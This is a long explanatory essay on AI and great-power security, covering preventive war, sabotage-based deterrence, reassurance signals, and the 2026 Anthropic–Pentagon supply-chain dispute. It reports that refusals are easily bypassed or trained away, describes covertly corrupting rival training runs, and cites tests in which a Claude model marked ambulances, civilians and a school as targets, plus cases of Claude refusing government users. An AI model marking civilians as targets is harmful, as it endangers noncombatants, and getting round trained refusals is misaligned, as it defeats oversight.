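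AI might also reduce ignorance. Niall Ferguson thinks one forecasting program is now about as good as the best human forecasters. But Weisiger (2025) points out in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* that an enemy can make itself unpredictable. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two roads, and the defender has enough troops to block only one. Even a perfect reasoner will block the wrong road half the time. A satellite that sees the attacker's columns would help, but better reasoning would not. Weisiger gives the historical example of Germany's defeat of France in 1940. If Allied commanders had understood the German plan sooner, they might have cut off and surrounded the attacking army. A better planner might have improved Germany's odds, but would not have removed the risk.

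If AI does not remove this uncertainty and lets armed forces act faster, Kennan's argument becomes stronger, especially for irreversible acts. Gardels writes in *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy* that Kissinger and his co-authors proposed that rivals agree on ways to gain more time for decisions in a crisis. In September 1983 a Soviet duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had enough time to decide that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. A rule protecting such time would limit how quickly a state uses its weapons, not how many it has. The rule would be hard to keep if one side feared losing its forces while it waited.

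Theologians and scholars of war have applied Niebuhr's warning about vanity to drones and AI, drawing on two of his judgements about the atomic bomb. He thought the United States had no choice but to develop the bomb while Germany seemed to be doing the same, but he criticised American leaders for not finding a less destructive way to show Japan its power. He also feared that Americans, used to mastering nature with technology, would lose patience with nations that resisted them and be tempted to start a preventive war. These writers infer that AI could encourage the same pride if leaders come to believe that a good enough model can take the uncertainty out of war. Niebuhr died in 1971, so this is a guess about what he would have said, but it fits his distinction between having a weapon and trusting oneself with it.

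Niebuhr worried that no other country could correct a very powerful one, but he could assume that the powerful country still needed thousands of its own people to fight, some of whom might object, leak or refuse. When a small team with Maven can do the work of a large targeting cell, far fewer people are there to notice a mistake or question an order. But rivals can catch up within months by copying the technology, which makes it harder for one state to stay beyond correction. The smaller number of people involved is likely to matter more in a single campaign, and copying is likely to matter more over several years.

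### Fear and common rules

Herz's security dilemma depends on uncertainty about a neighbour's intentions, and AI adds uncertainty about its capabilities. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Niall Ferguson argues that Xi Jinping could reasonably fear an American cyberattack before China catches up, and that Beijing might act first by taking control of the seas around Taiwan. His evidence about Xi's thinking is thin, consisting mainly of an article in which China's security chief called for more protection against the risks of frontier technologies. He is more convincing when he writes that press reports on the Iran war "almost certainly exaggerate" the importance of AI but almost certainly frighten America's adversaries.

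Fear is therefore a stronger reason for restraint than it was in Herz's time, but restraint is less likely to reassure other states. A government can expect its neighbours to notice if it leaves a shipyard idle, but if it declines to run another 10,000 copies of a model, they will probably assume that it is running them. It also has a reason to leave them uncertain, as Kissinger said in 2019. It can still reassure them through restraint they can see, such as keeping missiles or drones away from a border.

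The remaining reason, the duty to follow common rules, never depended on scarcity, so easy expansion does not change it. But it is hard to know which rules apply, since much of the rivalry between great powers consists of hacking, propaganda and economic pressure that stop short of war. Plummer (2025), in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone*, an article on the website War on the Rocks, argues that the trouble with AI in this area is that it is "too portable". A model an army built to find enemy ships might, with changes, help a government target voters or dissidents.

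Plummer takes the idea from Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which argues that different areas of life have their own principles and that injustice follows when people apply one area's principles to another. Money may buy a car, for example, but should not buy a court's verdict. Plummer applies this to diplomacy, information, war and trade, and sorts the uses of AI in peacetime rivalry into three groups. The United States would ban some, such as large-scale deception with fake videos and interference in elections. It would allow others under supervision, such as predicting an adversary's wartime decisions. It would encourage defensive uses, such as protecting power grids.

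Walzer's theory is mainly about how a community distributes goods among its members, so Plummer stretches it by applying it to rival states. His categories also overlap. A model that gives early warning of an attack, which he would encourage, may have to predict an adversary's decisions, which he would restrict. But the change he describes is real. Choosing bombing targets and writing propaganda used to require people with different training, and a government needed time to retrain one group to do the other's work. Now it may only need to give the same model new instructions. The shortage of trained people used to help keep war and peacetime rivalry separate, and if it no longer does, governments will need rules to keep them separate. The United States could adopt Plummer's rules even if no other state did, because they limit how it uses its capability without reducing it.

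### The state that holds back

Offensive realists would reply that a state cannot safely think this way about building AI. The best known of them, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, writes that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete", as quoted by India's World. On this view, a government can never be sure how much power is enough, because a neighbour that is peaceful today may have an aggressive leader in ten years. The argument is more pressing when capabilities are easy to expand. A navy that held back could watch its rival build battleships and had years to respond, but a state that declines to expand its AI may learn of a rival's expansion only when the rival uses it. If AI also speeds up AI research, a delay of a few months could grow into a gap that the state never closes.

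Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher accepted part of this. Gizmodo quotes them as writing that if the United States and its allies stopped developing AI weapons, the result would be "a less balanced world". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go much further. They argue that American institutions would enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored it, as Germany ignored the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union broke arms control agreements. They also argue that China is behind, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down. They want the United States to go as fast as it can and deny China the chips and tools it needs. Charles Ferguson also calls an AI arms treaty unwise, because governments can easily hide or falsify software and training data.

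The Soviet germ weapons programme supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating. But their confidence in American compliance would not reassure Beijing much, since a country can also withdraw from an agreement, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. In a section that they say an AI model largely wrote, they argue that computing power cannot be inspected or capped, yet their alternative is to control China's access to it. They concede that Chinese entities can get around the present controls, and cite at least 11 that sought restricted chips through cloud services. Controlling sales from a few factories is easier than inspecting data centres in China, but both require a government to know where the chips are.

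Weisiger questions whether being overtaken would be as bad as offensive realists think. A state with well-hidden nuclear weapons could still deter an attack on its core interests, however good its rival's software. In a conventional war, each side's firepower would quickly destroy the other's drones and sensors, so the rate of resupply would limit what better AI could achieve. Military superiority also did not let the United States impose the governments it wanted on Iraq and Afghanistan. His argument is weaker for cyberattacks, where he relies partly on critical systems being kept off the internet. The Stuxnet worm got into Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite this precaution, probably on a USB drive. His argument is also weaker for states without nuclear weapons, which have more to fear from falling behind.

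The two sides differ most over whether a state can ever have enough AI capability. Morgenthau thought a nuclear state could stop building once it was sure it could retaliate. Gardels reports that Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher asked at what point superiority in AI would stop mattering. They did not find an answer. War on the Rocks has published a related warning that some nuclear agreements relied on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, while a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. The nearest precedent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which Niall Ferguson cites as a case of striking self-restraint. But the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, probably too few to defeat the Soviet Union, so the case is weak evidence of how a state would behave with a monopoly on something plentiful.

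Even if offensive realists are right about building, they need not favour using force often. Mearsheimer publicly opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq because he thought it would waste American power. A government could accept his view of competition, build as much AI as it can, and still follow Kennan's and Niebuhr's advice on when to fight. Following that advice would become harder if AI could find and destroy another state's hidden nuclear weapons. The weaker state would then have a reason to attack before its rival was ready, whatever the rival intended.

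## Proposals to keep a decisive AI lead from causing war, 2025 and 2026

A state that expects a rival to overpower it with AI may prefer to attack while it still can. Three main proposals aim to prevent such a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that each power threaten to sabotage any rival that tries to get far ahead. Eric Drexler proposes using AI to build defences on all sides. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) propose that the United States show that it would not threaten its rivals' survival even if it could. Such reassurance helps most while rivals are unsure whether a decisive lead is coming, and is probably too weak once they are certain. Most of the evidence is theoretical, because no state has yet been close to such a lead.

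### Why a coming lead might cause a war

Rivals fear what a state might do with a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest call the worst possibility "trampling", which means threatening another country's survival. An AI far better than people at most mental work might design new weapons, carry out devastating cyberattacks or manipulate a rival's politics.

AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence by speeding up military research. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of submarines, which can retaliate after an attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030, scientists would make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the US Navy had deployed the last of its 12 planned Columbia-class submarines.

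The political scientist Robert Powell explained in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) how a large shift in power can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and that each would lose 10 by going to war. Today the declining state has a 60% chance of winning, so it expects 50 from fighting, and the rising state expects 30. Both would do better with a deal that gave the declining state 55 and the rising state 45. But in two years the rising state will have a 90% chance of winning. It will then expect 80 from a war and will accept no less, whatever it promised earlier, which leaves the declining state with 20 at most. The declining state can foresee this, so it fights now. Neither side has misjudged the other, but they fight because the rising state cannot bind itself to a bargain that it will later want to break.

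Governments have acted on similar fears. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before its first test, and decided against it.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research institute, lists possible targets for an attack on a rival's AI. They include data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves and the people who build them. Mueller adds that, rather than attack, China might prefer to let American companies reach artificial general intelligence first, copy what it could, and try to make better use of it.

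### Doubts that such an advantage is possible

The political scientist James Fearon argues in the same volume that AI is unlikely to free any state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost at once. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first try, because nobody can rehearse such an attack under real conditions. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could add decoys or move submarines to inland waters such as Lake Baikal. Building a perfect missile shield would be at least as hard as disarming the enemy, and the enemy might smuggle bombs past it.

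Fearon also doubts that wealth from AI would give a state much control over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it well against invasion.

Fearon makes a strong case against a sudden knockout blow. It is weaker over a decade, because in the submarine example a navy needs years to respond to new sensors, and research moves faster than shipbuilding. Fearon accepts that the countermeasures could be costly and create new dangers. States without nuclear weapons would have no such protection.

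Even if Fearon's argument is right, leaders may not believe it. Mueller points out that a government decides whether to attack based on what it expects AI to do, and that expectation may be wrong.

### What a rival has to believe before it strikes

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it, and 10 if it struck first and stopped the American lead. It thinks there is a chance of 0.3 that a decisive advantage is possible, a chance of 0.5 that the United States would then get one, and a chance of 0.3 that the United States would use it to dominate the rival. The rival's expected loss from waiting is

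0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 4.5

This expected loss is less than 10, so the rival waits. If the rival becomes certain that an advantage is possible and that the United States will get it, its expected loss rises to 0.3 × 100 = 30, so it strikes.

With these losses, the rival strikes if the product of the three chances is more than 0.1. In the first case it would wait even if it thought hostile use twice as likely, so the United States hardly needs to reassure it. In the second case, reassurance would have to lower the chance of hostile use from 0.3 to 0.1.

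Reassurance makes the most difference between these extremes. If the rival puts each of the first two chances at 0.8, its expected loss is 19.2, and it strikes. American measures that halved the chance it assigns to hostile use would cut the expected loss to 9.6, and it would wait. If it were certain of the American lead, the same measures would leave an expected loss of 15, and it would still strike.

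Doubt about AI prevents war in this calculation, but it may not always do so. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 volume, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to a breakthrough. She suggests a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, warns in his chapter that speed encourages companies and governments to take fewer safety precautions. Doubt probably calms leaders who weigh all the possibilities but alarms those who plan for the worst, as American officials did in 1949 when they assumed the Soviet Union was working on a hydrogen bomb.

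### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy*, naming it after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They want to stop any state from getting a decisive lead, so that nobody has to trust a state not to abuse one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang then headed Scale AI, which prepares training data.

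Under their scheme, the great powers would watch each other's AI projects. If one tried to gain dominance, perhaps by having AI systems rapidly build better ones, its rivals would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally to bombing. A government that expected this response would have little reason to try. The proposal combines this threat with controls to keep advanced chips and model weights from terrorists, and with investment to avoid falling behind.

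This plan avoids the problem Powell described because it does not rely on promises about how a state would use overwhelming power. In a reply to critics later in 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja claimed that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them" (quoted in Patell and Guest).

The most direct criticism comes from Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr doubts the threat is believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also thinks intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, since no clear line separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block the strike,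 so states would have a reason to hurry. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia". Mazarr adds that the scheme requires each side to be ready to attack first, whereas Cold War deterrence rested on the ability to strike back after an attack.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, argues that it is harder to deter a state from developing a capability than from using it, because a government cannot make a clear threat about something it cannot describe, and its rival may accept great risks for an enormous prize. Lonergan thinks threats against power supplies, data centres and access to chips might still influence a rival.

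Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets applies more to bombing than to covert sabotage, since one well-placed insider could spoil a training run. But models are easy to copy, which limits what sabotage can achieve. Developers save copies throughout training, so if they notice the damage quickly, they can go back to an earlier copy and lose only a few days. The leading models of 2026 also took less compute to train than outsiders had thought, which makes it harder for an attacker to be sure of finding every important project.

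Sabotage that carries little loss for the attacker could also make attacks more common. In the illustration, a rival with an expected loss of 4.5 waits because striking would mean a loss of 10. If covert sabotage would mean a loss of only 3, it strikes. Mueller notes that a state is hard to deter with threats of retaliation if it expects its attack to remain secret. The scheme might therefore prevent a bid for dominance but cause constant smaller attacks, any of which could escalate.

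### How a state could show restraint

Patell and Guest consider the possibility that the United States gets far ahead anyway. They propose that it still build powerful AI but not use it to threaten another country's survival. They think this would serve American interests, because the harm from a war with a nuclear-armed rival would probably outweigh the benefit of being able to overpower that rival.

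They see two main obstacles. The first is shifting power, a problem close to Powell's. A promise made today has to hold in a future where the United States is much stronger and has less to fear from breaking it. The second is shifting intentions. A new president may want different things, and even the same president may become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

A government can make its promises more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of costly signal, following a scheme by the political scientist Kai Quek:

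| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Effect on an aggressive government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break | Restrains it if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Sending troops to a border in a crisis | None, because the money is already gone |
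| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running a military base abroad | None, because it pays either way |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by behaving well | Valuable assets that it forfeits if it attacks | Restrains it if the assets are worth at least as much as the gain from domination |

Suppose an aggressive government would gain 80 by dominating its rivals. If it has already spent 20 on the signal, it ends up with 60 if it dominates them and −20 if it does not, so domination is still better by 80. If the 20 is instead a deposit that it forfeits by dominating them, it ends up with 60 if it dominates and 0 if it does not, so domination is better by 60. The deposit would have to be worth at least 80 to change the government's choice.

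A peaceful government also cannot prove its intentions just by spending money. An aggressive government has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack, so it would spend as much and wait. In most versions of Patell and Guest's model, the effective signals make an aggressive government behave like a peaceful one, rather than revealing to a rival which kind it faces.

Shifting intentions make this harder. Suppose a rival is certain of the American lead and believes the American government is peaceful now, but thinks it will turn aggressive with probability *p*. In the model, the rival waits only if *p* is no greater than its loss from striking divided by its loss from domination. With the values used earlier, *p* can be at most 0.1. The United States holds a presidential election every four years, and few foreign governments would be at least 90 percent sure that the next winner will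 be peaceful.

A stronger method is to remove the option, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States could build AI that lacks the skills needed for domination, or AI that refuses to help with it no matter who asks. A rival that believed the guarantee would have no reason to fear that AI. But dangerous skills may develop as a model's general capabilities improve. Users often find ways around a model's refusals, and anyone with the weights can train the refusals away at little expense. A model that will not design weapons might still make discoveries that lead to weapons, or help build a successor without its limits. The rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret AI system elsewhere, a verification problem that AI treaties share.

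### Pledges, rules and hostages

Public pledges and regular talks are the measures the United States could take soonest. Pledges are easy to make, so they prove little. But Patell and Guest think continued contact would help with the problem of changing intentions, because each new administration could renew the pledge and American diplomats could find out whether rivals believed it.

The United States could also put respect for other states' sovereignty, which it has already promised in the UN Charter, into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. The government could require monitoring of any copy of a model without this provision and require that changes to the specification be made in public. An official who wanted to use the model for an attack would then have to break rules or ask others for help, which might slow the attack or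 expose it.

Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president to consult Congress before any first strike, meaning an attack intended to prevent retaliation. They warn that older wording may not cover AI. For example, a 2014 bill that did not pass defined a significant armed conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Patell and Guest would also close gaps in the law on covert action, which lets a president delay telling Congress, and stop the Pentagon from limiting reports on its most secret AI-designed weapons to a few members of Congress. These rules could backfire if rivals took them as a sign that such weapons were nearly ready.

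In an escrow arrangement, the United States would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it attacked. The most practical asset may be AI chips. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise not to attack, and because chips are scarce, the threat of losing them would provide reassurance. But the deposit might have to be enormous, since a country made rich by AI might be able to do without today's chips. The United States might also recover the chips by force, though it would then have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

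Patell and Guest also consider automatic punishments, such as cutting the power to military data centres after a first strike. They compare these with the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used that procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. Even an automatic punishment may therefore depend on governments agreeing that the trigger was valid. A machine that cut the power by itself would avoid this dispute, but an enemy might trick it into acting.

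American conduct in 2026 made reassurance harder. Patell and Guest's paper is dated 23 February, five days before the United States began its air campaign against Iran. An attack on a state without nuclear weapons is weak evidence of how Washington would treat China, but it will not have strengthened Washington's reputation for restraint. Mueller notes that foreign governments usually trust actions over words and notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

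However, a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does. If the best AI continues to spread within months, a temporary arrangement could be enough. It would be much less useful if the leader kept its best models secret and used them to increase its lead.

### Building defences on all sides

In the 1980s the engineer Drexler proposed weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* he extends the idea to whole military forces. He expects advanced AI to make it much faster to design, manufacture and deploy complicated systems. Rival states could then all build defences at the same time, on a huge scale, while checking that nobody was building new means of attack.

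Drexler expects defensive weapons to be far more numerous than offensive ones, but does not assume that they are better. If four interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success, met every missile, only about one ten-missile attack in 60 would get a missile through, provided that the interceptors fail independently. That is a generous assumption, because decoys or a shared software fault could defeat all four at once. The defender also needs to know that the attacker will not build hundreds more missiles, so the plan depends on inspection.

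Drexler wants governments to plan for a "late pivot", a switch from competition to cooperation once the danger is obvious. He does not ask them to stop competing now. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* he argues that they will have good reason to switch, because no state can be sure of winning. Each will be uncertain about its own future AI, its rival's AI and what its rival has stolen. If one state became confident of victory, the other might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon high above the coast to destroy electronics.

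Planning of this kind takes few resources and commits nobody to disarm, so it is the easiest part of the proposal for a government to accept. The main weakness is the timing. Drexler expects AI to produce secure software first, then ways for states to check on each other without revealing secrets, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and overwhelming defences last. The defences would therefore arrive after the period in which a losing state had most reason to strike. New factories could also produce missiles as easily as interceptors, and a state that finished its shield early could attack while protected by it, as Jervis warned about shields over cities. To avoid this, rivals would have to add defences at the same pace.

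Physical production may also be slower than Drexler hopes. The planned increase in Patriot interceptor production will take seven years. Fearon argues that even an excellent AI design requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Robots might eventually remove some of these delays, but a government can't rely on them if a crisis comes before they exist.

### Surviving a rival's lead

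Two RAND proposals rely less on AI and more on ordinary preparation. In one, which Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also improve its intelligence on AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and strengthen its society against AI attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers strengthening society the most important part. It includes better cybersecurity, backup systems, dispersed data centres and plans for running essential services after an attack.

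Mazarr thinks this would be enough because superintelligence will probably arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give either side complete control. He also reports that Chinese experts mostly see AI as a gradual competition and do not yet expect a sudden strategic defeat. If AI research suddenly accelerated, Mazarr's proposed pledge not to attack would face the same problems of shifting power and intentions as any other promise, but the preparations would still be useful.

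*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster, whoever leads in AI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. It recommends making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter AI-enabled forces.

Resilience can reduce a rival's temptation to strike even when it is certain of an American lead. In the illustration, the rival expected to lose 30 by waiting and 10 by striking, assuming the strike worked. If dispersed data centres and backups cut the chance of success to 0.3, the rival would expect to lose 31 by striking (10 from the strike itself, plus a 0.7 chance of still losing 30), slightly more than by waiting.

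The rival's resilience also helps to keep the peace. If secure nuclear forces and well-defended networks reduced the rival's loss under domination from 100 to 30, it would expect to lose only 9 by waiting and would not strike. The United States may therefore be safer if China is confident that it could survive an American lead. American politicians would find this hard to accept, though their predecessors accepted something similar in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences.

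Governments cannot adopt all these proposals in full. The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang depends on rivals being able to sabotage data centres, which Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller all want to protect. Keeping chips abroad as a hostage deliberately makes their owner more vulnerable. Mueller concludes that a state cannot maximise both its own protection and the reassurance that its vulnerability gives rivals. Other measures involve less of a trade-off. A government that can reliably trace cyberattacks makes secret sabotage riskier and is less likely to blame the wrong country, without threatening anyone. Rivals may also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race using game theory and finds that such shared risks could create conditions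 for cooperation on keeping dangerous AI from spreading.

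## Limits set by AI suppliers: Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026

A company that supplies AI can also limit how a military uses it, at least until the military finds another supplier. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, so it excluded the company from its work. Within hours, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a contract. One federal court later ruled that the government had punished Anthropic illegally, while another upheld the exclusion. Replacing Claude took the Pentagon months, but no public evidence shows that the refusal kept AI out of any weapon.

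### The ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

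These limits covered how Claude could be used, and they existed mainly as written terms. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude on its own systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked it, change the model or shut it down.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The order was part of the strategy that required the armed forces to field new models within 30 days. It appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", terms close to those Carr had used in 1939. The clause would cover autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon's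 directive permits them after senior review.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, traded emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to March. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called the company's concerns "understandable", but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and end its business with the Pentagon, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

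Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company, including business unrelated to the armed forces. The bombing of Iran began the following day, and the Pentagon used Claude to support it, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

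The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had just called the company an unacceptable threat in a memo, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws. Both let the government exclude a supplier that might tamper with the technology it buys, for example by hiding malicious code in it. But the laws define the risk differently, and challenges to designations under them go to different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

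| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | The Pentagon's national security systems | Purchases across the federal government |
| **Who might cause the harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What that party might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
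| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| **Ruling in 2026** | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld by two votes to one on 25 September |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation. The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed one company's financial loss against the danger of a court managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, this left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work for other agencies.

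In the August ruling, Lin found that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government's account of the danger had also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he no longer made this claim, and the government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version. Michael had written the risk assessment himself while negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Lin concluded that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, in breach of the Fifth. But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

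Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined him, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, and that Anthropic does so when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law and no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

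The different wording of the two laws therefore explains much of the split, but the judges also read the facts differently. Lin saw the Pentagon's actions as punishment for speech, while Katsas saw a contract dispute, because the Pentagon had kept dealing with Anthropic through years of its public campaigning for AI safety, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* describes. There is evidence for both views. The Pentagon did break with the company over a contract term, but in his own memo Michael also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons.

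They also stressed different facts about the technology. By the time of the appeal ruling, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already in use, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority relied instead on what the company could build into the next version, and on occasions when Claude had refused government users. Lin's order describes one such refusal in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests every new version and decides when to install it, which makes a hidden refusal less likely, though tests can't cover every situation that arises in a war.

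Henderson objected that the words around "manipulate" all describe hostile or deceptive acts, so a company that openly enforces its contract should not be covered. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). National Law Review adds that the ruling could reach any software company able to cut off a customer who does not pay. The objection is serious, because a label that applies to nearly every software supplier gives little warning about any of them. The majority's best reply is that Congress wrote "any person" in the later law where it had written "an adversary" in the earlier one.

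On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings of this kind since 2018. Meanwhile, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon work, and Lin's injunction against the wider bans remains in force. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk.

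### The case for each side

Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose whom to kill, given how grave a mistake would be, and that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. Whatever the law allows, a shortage of analysts has kept agencies from studying more than a few people closely. Under "all lawful uses", the only limits on surveillance would be laws that Congress wrote when that shortage still existed.

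Tests published in November by the evaluation firm Vals AI provide some evidence for the argument about reliability. In the tests, leading models marked military targets in battlefield images. According to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*, some models marked surrendering soldiers, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances and civilians. Models were also shown satellite photographs of the school in Minab that an American strike hit in February. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 percent of its responses, while OpenAI's three models never did. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and repeated that today's leading models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

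The tests do not show that Claude played a part in the real strike. Bloomberg reported in September that flawed intelligence, outdated images and too much reliance on AI had contributed to it, and that some staff at Central Command had trusted Maven too much when selecting targets. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. If Bloomberg is right, the strike exposes a gap in Anthropic's two limits. They barred weapons that act without people, but people who trust software too much can make the same mistakes.

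The Pentagon's first argument was that the president and the defence secretary, not Anthropic, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, who appoints the defence secretary. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A company that refuses for good reasons now could later refuse for bad ones, and the public could not vote it out.

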